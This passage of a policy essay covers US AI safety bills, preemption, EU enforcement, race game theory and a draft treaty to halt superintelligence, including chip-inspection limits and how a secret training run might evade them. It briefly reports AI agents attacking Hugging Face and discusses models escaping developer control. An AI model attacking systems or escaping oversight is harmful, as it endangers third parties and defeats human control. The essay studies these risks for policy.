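Anthropic's draft goes well beyond the Accord. It would require large developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

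The draft limits the power to stop a model much more tightly. The government could do so only if it could foresee that the model might soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale, though officials would not have to wait for one because the test concerns future risk.

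Anthropic has a good reason to want a judge involved. Its dispute with the Pentagon over military use suggests that an official who can halt a model might do so to punish a company for something else. But a court case takes time, and if the company had already released the model, people would be using it in the meantime.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by June 2026 it was asking Congress for mandatory reviews of models. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that it had also adopted "reverse federalism", its term for having Congress build on existing state laws. In September, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it called publicly for mandatory national safety rules. The company had begun lobbying for mandatory reviews before the attack, though the attack may have changed minds there. A person familiar with the industry's thinking gave Semafor a simpler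 explanation, that states were passing laws before Congress could override them and companies were growing impatient.

A company that would gain from a law may still be right that the law is needed. Legislators can learn a lot from the company's draft about which tests are practical, but they should be more sceptical of clauses that limit who can stop a release.

### Should federal law override the states?

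Disagreement over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has kept Congress from agreeing on AI legislation since 2025. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Supporters tried again with a defence bill later that year but failed, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

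The best argument for preemption is that a company trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California required one safety test and New York another, developers would have to run both, even if the second produced no new information. The best argument against preemption is that states have passed safety laws and Congress has not, so overriding the state laws before a good federal law exists would reduce protection.

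Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a compromise in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), their 269-page draft would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. In exchange, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards.

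Safety groups objected immediately. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. Carson also co-founded Public First and is a leader in its network, which Anthropic helps to fund. He opposes broad preemption, but Anthropic's own draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

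Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of their bill, the FRONTIER Act, that summer. By November Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new version would protect stricter state laws, but companies would still have to satisfy the strictest state and so would lose much of what they hope to gain from preemption. Better drafting won't resolve this conflict, because the two sides want opposite things.

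### One senator's objection

On 29 September 2026, the day the Accord's signatories met Trump, Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make safety reviews mandatory. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

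Warner tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected and blocked it. This shows that Warner had no quicker way around Cruz's committee, but not that most senators opposed the bill.

Cruz said that the bill gave the board too much authority and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", which Anthropic's draft also proposes. He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that his own talks on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had already stalled.

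He and other Republican leaders also argue that regulation would help China. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson telling CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". How much Warner's bill would delay releases depends on how developers used the 45 days. If they only waited, each release would come 45 days later. If they ran their own final tests during that time, the delay would be much shorter. Johnson's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended pause than against a review with a deadline, like Warner's.

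### Enforcement in Europe

The EU has overcome most of these obstacles. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also impose the fines described earlier. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

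Europe has been less firm about the rest of the Act. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, so the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Most high-risk duties now start in December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028, a year late.

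Critics of regulation can fairly say that the EU passed rules before anyone knew how to follow them, and critics of the industry may also be right that companies won more time by complaining. The delays don't apply to the duties on general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence of how the Commission will treat frontier developers.

It will take years to find out whether the EU's AI Act works. The European Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and did not impose a fine until December 2025. At that speed, an AI Act case opened in August 2026 would end in August 2028, so four months without a fine would be very weak evidence about whether the Act works. The developer may also have replaced the model several times by the end of a case, so the power to demand information and order changes probably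 matters more than the fines.

### Did voters ask for AI regulation?

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue of AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor.

In another NBC poll, taken in October, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Both that figure and the earlier total can be accurate, because a voter can name several issues as major factors but only one as the most important. Together they suggest that many people cared about the subject but few put it first.

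It is also unclear what the 56% cared about. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes them as concerned with "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the same answers as being about data centres alone. Either way, the figure mixes opposition to data centres with worry about AI.

In NBC's exit poll for the US midterms, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in ten states, and by one count voters sided against the industry in all but one. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who had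 taken a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

Even so, the issue of data centres may not have decided those races. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though it suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

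Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of support for rules on frontier models. *Reason* says voters worry mainly about electricity prices. Someone who votes against a data centre because of those prices may have no opinion about safety audits. A ban in one Ohio town also doesn't make any model safer if the developer can train it elsewhere. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that the centres also represent people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. He may well be right, but audits and pre-release tests would not protect those jobs.

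Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, which is the best evidence of broader concern. This gives politicians a reason to act on AI but doesn't show which policies voters want. So far, Congress has moved faster on electricity than on AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protection for households against the cost of powering data centres, while no frontier safety bill had received a comparable vote.

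### The main federal proposals

The table lists the main proposals. It draws on Crowell & Moring, Lau and colleagues, Roll Call, Baker Botts, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) and a report by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

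| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would enforce it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner and Schatz | Access to models 45 days before release; safety plans; incident reports | A new board in the Commerce Department | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | A federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI | Energy Department | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
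| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Audits, safety assessments and incident reports | Commerce Department | Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Review before release, normally within 30 days | National Security Agency, under Commerce Department rules | In House committees since November |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The ability to shut a system down | Homeland Security Department | Introduced in July |
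| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | No release of superintelligence; a pause on advanced development | A federal agency that does not yet exist | Introduced in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, safety plans and outside evaluation | Commerce Department, through a judge | Private draft |

The proposals differ most in how the government could stop a dangerous model. Suppose that shortly before a company plans to release a model, government testers find that it can help people make a biological weapon. Under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, the company would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to go to court. Under the Kill Switch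 Act, the company could release the model if it could shut it down later, and the government could order a shutdown only after certain catastrophic incidents.

A government with too few experts could fail even with the strongest of these powers. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill lets a company release its model if the agency misses its deadline. If six developers each released four models a year, the agency would have about two 30-day reviews under way at any time, which seems manageable. The bill also requires a review after each substantial modification, and if these were five times as common as new models, the total would rise to about 12 at a time. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let Congress weaken the law by underfunding the agency.

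### What the new Congress could pass

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the 56 Democrats will need at least four Republicans. A modest bill could plausibly win that many. Josh Hawley of Missouri supports mandatory testing before release, Kennedy wants a kill switch, and Cruz says he still wants a law on catastrophic risk.

A veto would be much harder to overcome. An override takes two-thirds of both houses, which means 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump, who opposes new regulation, will remain in office until January 2029.

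He might still sign legislation. He signed the Accord, which includes a sentence about possibly turning its steps into law, and both he and Cruz want to limit state regulation. The obvious bargain is a federal safety law in exchange for preempting state laws. The elections made that bargain harder to reach, because Democrats now have less reason to give up state laws. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues.

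Congress also has to decide who will write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority.

Governments can act on AI. US states have passed safety laws, the EU has one in force, and Congress has acted quickly in other emergencies, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasts those examples with a long record of inaction on technology. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended at least $32 billion for AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up. Given that record, a narrow federal law on incident reports and testing is more likely than a licensing system or a ban, though a serious accident could change what is possible within weeks. If Congress wrote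 a law that quickly, it would be more likely to make the mistakes that Paul and Johnson warn about, which is a reason to work out the details beforehand.

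## Could countries agree to limit or slow AI?

Countries could probably now verify that others were obeying a limit on the largest AI training runs, because such runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms reduce that number every year, so the checks would become less reliable unless countries also restricted some research. Whether governments want a limit depends on how they weigh the danger they share against the advantage of getting ahead. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and warn each other of serious incidents, but not to limit how powerful their models become.

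### Why one country's law may not be enough

A national law can't stop a laboratory abroad from training a dangerous model for its own use, and people everywhere could suffer if that model escaped control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

Rivals could also catch up while one country held back. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but other countries did not, the next country might need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, and nobody knows how far today's models are from superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. But six months is little time to solve a hard research problem,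 so a country that wants a long delay needs others to join it.

### Two games that countries might be playing

People who think a joint slowdown is hopeless usually have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, as in the earlier example of two companies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises their argument: if we don't build it, China will, and that would be worse.

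In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and defects only because it fears the other will. Good information about the other side can be enough to make both hold back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same race can be either game. In their model, two countries each choose a careful pace or a fast one. One of them will build the technology first and gain more than the other. If either chooses the fast pace, both suffer a shared loss that represents the risk of catastrophe.

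Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that races against a careful rival has an 80% chance of winning. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is 10 and when it is 40.

| What the rival does | Careful, cost 10 | Race, cost 10 | Careful, cost 40 | Race, cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
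| Takes care | 60 | 74 | 60 | 44 |
| Races | 26 | 50 | −4 | 20 |

At a cost of 10, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a cost of 40, it does better by making the same choice as its rival. The change comes at a cost of 24 because racing against a careful rival raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and winning is worth 80 more than losing, which gives an expected gain of 24.

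A government's beliefs about AI therefore determine which game it thinks it is in. If it expects the loser to be at the winner's mercy, the prize for racing is large and it will probably see a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks a follower would soon share most of the benefits, the prize is smaller. With second place worth 70 instead of 20, the change happens at a cost of only 9.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger of a race to superintelligence makes the race an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. It also warns that if a state's survival were at stake, no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cooperation may become possible when a model of the race includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

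Both countries have to see the danger, however. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments judge it alike. If one government puts the harm at 10 and the other puts it at 40, the less worried one will race regardless, and the more worried one will then race too. American officials who fear superintelligence would therefore gain little by persuading only Washington.

### When would a country pause alone?

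In the table, racing is always the best reply to a rival that races, because both countries face the same danger once either speeds up. In the KU Leuven model mentioned earlier, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the danger depends on who wins. A country that pauses develops AI safely if it still wins, while a country that races has a 15% chance of losing control. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

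They find that a big enough danger can make even a lone pause rational. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these results:

- If losing control would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each country pauses whatever the other does.

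If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, those boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A country with a large lead in AI may be willing to pause because it expects to win anyway, but the country behind may see a chance to overtake it and keep racing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of AI is growing, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. The evidence about governments is weaker than they suggest, because Trump has since revoked one of their examples, President Biden's order on safety tests.

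It is also unclear how hard China is trying to reach superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to promote the story of a race to superintelligence. If that is right, American leaders could create the race they fear. They could then lose it, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or lose control of AI.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

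Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which might take decades. Its main limits are on the number of calculations used in training.

| Size of training run | Rule |
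|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Some models that companies have already released exceed that limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the limit. MIRI chose a low limit partly because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

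A developer would have to submit its code and training data before starting a run in the monitored range. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

Countries would also have to find their AI chips. Within 120 days, they would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility, open to inspection. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they could not be confident about what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

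The most unusual part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or enable training outside monitored facilities. Governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked, and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier development.

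Each government would penalise researchers and companies under its own laws. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. A government caught working towards superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other countries could eventually act to disrupt the project. The draft would keep chips in known places, partly to make them easier to disable.

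An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee all this. It would act by consensus, so either government could block a decision.

### Is a halt worth its costs?

The argument for the draft begins with how much could be lost. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and note that governments regulate nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks. They want a halt soon because, they argue, a model that can automate AI research would be dangerous just to run, and controlling how people use chips is harder than controlling training.

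These survey answers are opinions about something nobody has observed, but the argument for a halt doesn't depend on their accuracy, because even a 1% chance of extinction would justify a large sacrifice. It matters more whether a halt would reduce that chance and whether it would create other dangers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that limiting AI would help. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against non-proliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost of training a given model keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive. They also think that relying on a few approved developers would make society fragile, because a single failure could do great damage. They prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by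 using AI to find software flaws before criminals do.

MIRI would respond to the falling cost by banning the research that causes it. On resilience, Scher and colleagues fear that some attacks will remain much cheaper than the defence. Biological weapons are a plausible example, since a new pathogen could spread faster than factories could make a vaccine. Their more basic disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether people could correct mistakes. Resilience is the better policy if AI spreads slowly and people can correct mistakes as they go, but it would not help them recover if one mistake with superintelligence were permanent.

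Another objection is that the agreement would itself concentrate power. Two governments, one of them a dictatorship, would decide what the rest of the world could train, and they would monitor scientists. MIRI concedes that a government could abuse these powers, but argues that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reply if superintelligence is coming soon and someone could control it. Otherwise, there is little benefit to justify the surveillance. Giving other countries seats on the council and setting an expiry date would reduce the danger, though each might also weaken the agreement.

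Anthropic objects that a pause would shift work to less careful developers. This is a convincing argument against a pause by one company or country, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft, which would also cover rivals. The objection still partly applies to the draft, because any developer that evaded the inspectors would probably be among the least careful. How much this matters depends on how large a project someone could hide.

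### How many chips would a secret project need?

A training run of 10²⁶ calculations, California's threshold, would take about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. Each chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ over the roughly 7.8 million seconds in 90 days.

Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 of these chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. So a secret project with 32,000 chips would run a high risk of discovery.

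That risk falls as algorithms improve. MIRI uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the requirement halves about every eight months (plausible range five to 14 months). The table shows how many chips would be needed to reach the ability that takes 32,000 chips today.

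| Halving time | Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 17,700 | 9,800 | 1,600 |
| About 8 months | 3 times | 10,700 | 3,600 | 130 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6,100 | 1,200 | 8 |

At the middle rate, a secret project becomes hard to find within a few years. At the fastest rate, five years of progress would bring it below the draft's limit of 16 chips. The estimates rely on models released up to 2023, so the current rate could be outside this range. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, with a sevenfold reduction in the computing power needed.

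The inspectors' job looks harder in two other cases. A developer willing to wait a year instead of 90 days would need only about 7,900 chips for the original run. The draft also bans runs a hundredth that size, which would take only about 320 chips for 90 days, so a government could break MIRI's rule with a cluster that inspectors might well miss. One such violation would probably do little harm with today's methods, because many existing models are larger, but it would let researchers test new algorithms in secret.

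A government could also break the agreement openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 chips, it could finish the original run in 29 days. The expulsion would warn the other countries, but they would have less than a month to respond.

### What inspectors can and cannot check

Inspectors can already count the chips in a building they are allowed to enter and measure the building's electricity use. Chips are also easier to track than most goods because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

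This advantage may not last, because US restrictions on chip sales to China give Chinese companies a reason to build their own supply chain. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China has placed few orders even for the best chip it is allowed to buy, and that its own chips are many years behind. If China catches up, inspectors will need access to factories in China as well as Taiwan.

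It is harder to check what the chips are doing without seeing military or commercial secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that each country account for all its large-scale computing and show that all of it was used for permitted work. It favours tracking chips over electricity or algorithms because this can be less intrusive. It identifies six largely independent methods, which use security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Several methods together would be harder to fool than one, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices.

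Reliable remote monitoring of AI chips isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress a year later. Until such chips exist, inspectors would need to be at the data centres, or the chips would need to be switched off. A simpler measure is to connect the chips with slow cables, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

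Inspectors can't yet check directly whether a model is dangerous, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computing power as a substitute. According to the paper, it would be better to approve a model when its developer could make a convincing case that it was safe, but the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that.

Inspectors also lack a good way to tell whether developers are secretly using a permitted model to help design its successor. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that existing models were probably too weak for this to matter much. But if Amodei is right that AI now helps to build its successors, inspectors would have to monitor how developers use models as well as how they train them. Nobody knows how difficult that would be. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support work on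 tools for such inspections.

### Three treaties

Past treaties show how much inspection and penalties matter. The table compares three on what outsiders could check and what cheats lost.

| Treaty | What outsiders could check | What defectors lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Almost nothing, as it has no inspectors | Very little | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
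| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | Declared nuclear material, later some undeclared sites | Trade, through sanctions, and sometimes security | Few new nuclear states, but some cheating |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (in force 1989) | Reported production, and gases in the air | Trade in the banned chemicals, or funding | Countries phased out nearly all of them |

The Soviet Union helped found the biological weapons treaty, then employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons program that violated it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other countries could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it doubted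 that inspectors would catch violators and feared that inspections would expose its companies' secrets. AI companies could also object that inspections would expose their secrets.

Nuclear programmes are much easier to monitor, because making a bomb takes rare material and usually large plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency watches more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 cameras. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, because they normally visited only the sites it had declared. Countries then agreed on stronger powers for inspectors, which many have accepted. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite the penalties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty is widely credited with keeping the number of nuclear states low, at nine today, but a record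 like that would not satisfy MIRI, which thinks a single superintelligence could end the world.

The Montreal Protocol combined good evidence with a clear reason to join. Countries outside it could not trade the restricted chemicals with members, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

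However, companies had affordable substitutes for most of the ozone-destroying chemicals. A country that limits AI gives up some of the technology's benefits and has no substitute for a lead over its rivals. The threat to the ozone layer was also easier to measure than the threat from superintelligence, so governments had less to argue about.

An AI treaty could resemble the one on nuclear weapons as long as training a dangerous AI system takes tens of thousands of chips. If a few hundred become enough, it will look more like the one on biological weapons, because a small team with ordinary-looking equipment could break it. That possibility is the best argument for tracking chips early, even before governments decide what to ban.

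### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade before President Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

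On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. His remarks, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), suggest the modest aim of guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings. Such talks could still change how each government sees the race. If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous behaviour in their models, both governments might see it as an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. The warning channel is less likely to change their views, because each side decides what to report.

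Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises are worthwhile but hard to verify, since neither country is likely to let the other inspect its military command systems. Neither promise limits how powerful a model either country may train.

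Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that believes this will be reluctant to accept a limit, even one its rival would also accept.

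The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will be an urgent topic there because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United Nations has focused more on shared advice than on shared rules. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The panel's reports could help governments agree on how large the danger is, which matters a great deal in both models of the race. But the panel's mandate excludes military AI, and neither body can inspect a data centre or punish a country. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected any attempt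 by international bodies to control AI centrally, so a binding limit is more likely to start with the United States and China than at the UN.

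## Can technical safety research replace rules and politics?

Technical safety research can't replace rules, but it could make them much easier to enforce. If precautions cost a developer very little, it has little reason to skip them, and a modest penalty can be enough to deter it from doing so. In 2026 researchers showed that AI agents can reduce a range of well-defined faults in other models. Nobody has shown that this works for faults that people don't know how to measure. Even a perfect method wouldn't settle who may use AI and for what.

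### Who has to cooperate?

The classic argument for putting technical work first comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, the institute whose researchers drafted the treaty against superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) groups strategies for reducing the danger according to how many people must cooperate for each to work.

Some strategies for managing AI risk work only if everyone cooperates. For example, if any laboratory could build an AI that kills everybody, a ban would fail as soon as one group ignored it. Other strategies need only a majority, such as most of a legislature or most members of the UN. The rest are local, meaning one group with enough talent and money can carry them out.

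In his chapter, Yudkowsky dismissed strategies that need everyone's cooperation as unworkable, though people keep proposing them. He thought strategies that need a majority sometimes work, but only after decades of effort and with some luck, and he warned that historians write mostly about the movements that had an effect. He usually preferred local strategies because raising $100 million, though hard, is much easier than changing politics worldwide.

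The strategies that can work also depend on how much damage a single AI can do. If the first powerful AI can't cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of safe AIs can protect people from a few unsafe ones, it is enough for most developers to be careful. Yudkowsky accepted that laws could help in that case, for instance by penalising researchers whose AIs cause harm.

But he thought it more likely that AI would improve in sudden jumps. The first system past some threshold might be able to wipe out humanity or stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. In that case, one group would have to solve alignment before anybody built such a system to a lower standard. He recommended preparing for this harder case because a method that keeps a rapidly improving AI safe should also work on a slowly improving one, while the reverse may not be true.

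This argument runs into difficulty if the group that solves alignment does not build the first powerful AI, because the group would then have to persuade the builders to use its method. If several developers could each cause a catastrophe, and no safe AI could stop them, all of them would have to agree to use the method. Yudkowsky considered this case hopeless but unlikely. A group could avoid it by building the first powerful AI itself and using it to stop everyone else, but few people outside the group would have agreed to give the group that power.

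### Protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related proposal, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people should speed up technologies that protect against danger and slow down those that create it. This can help even if every technology eventually gets invented, because the order in which they arrive matters. A vaccine that is ready a year before somebody releases an engineered virus will save many people who would die if it were ready a year after.

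Speeding up beneficial technology is also easier than slowing dangerous technology, the other half of Bostrom's advice. Yudkowsky called speeding up a local strategy, whereas slowing a technology needs a majority and stopping it tends to need everyone. This gave people who feared AI a good reason to do research instead of campaigning. Muehlhauser (2012) applied similar reasoning to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people, and recommended ways to make a controlled explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one.

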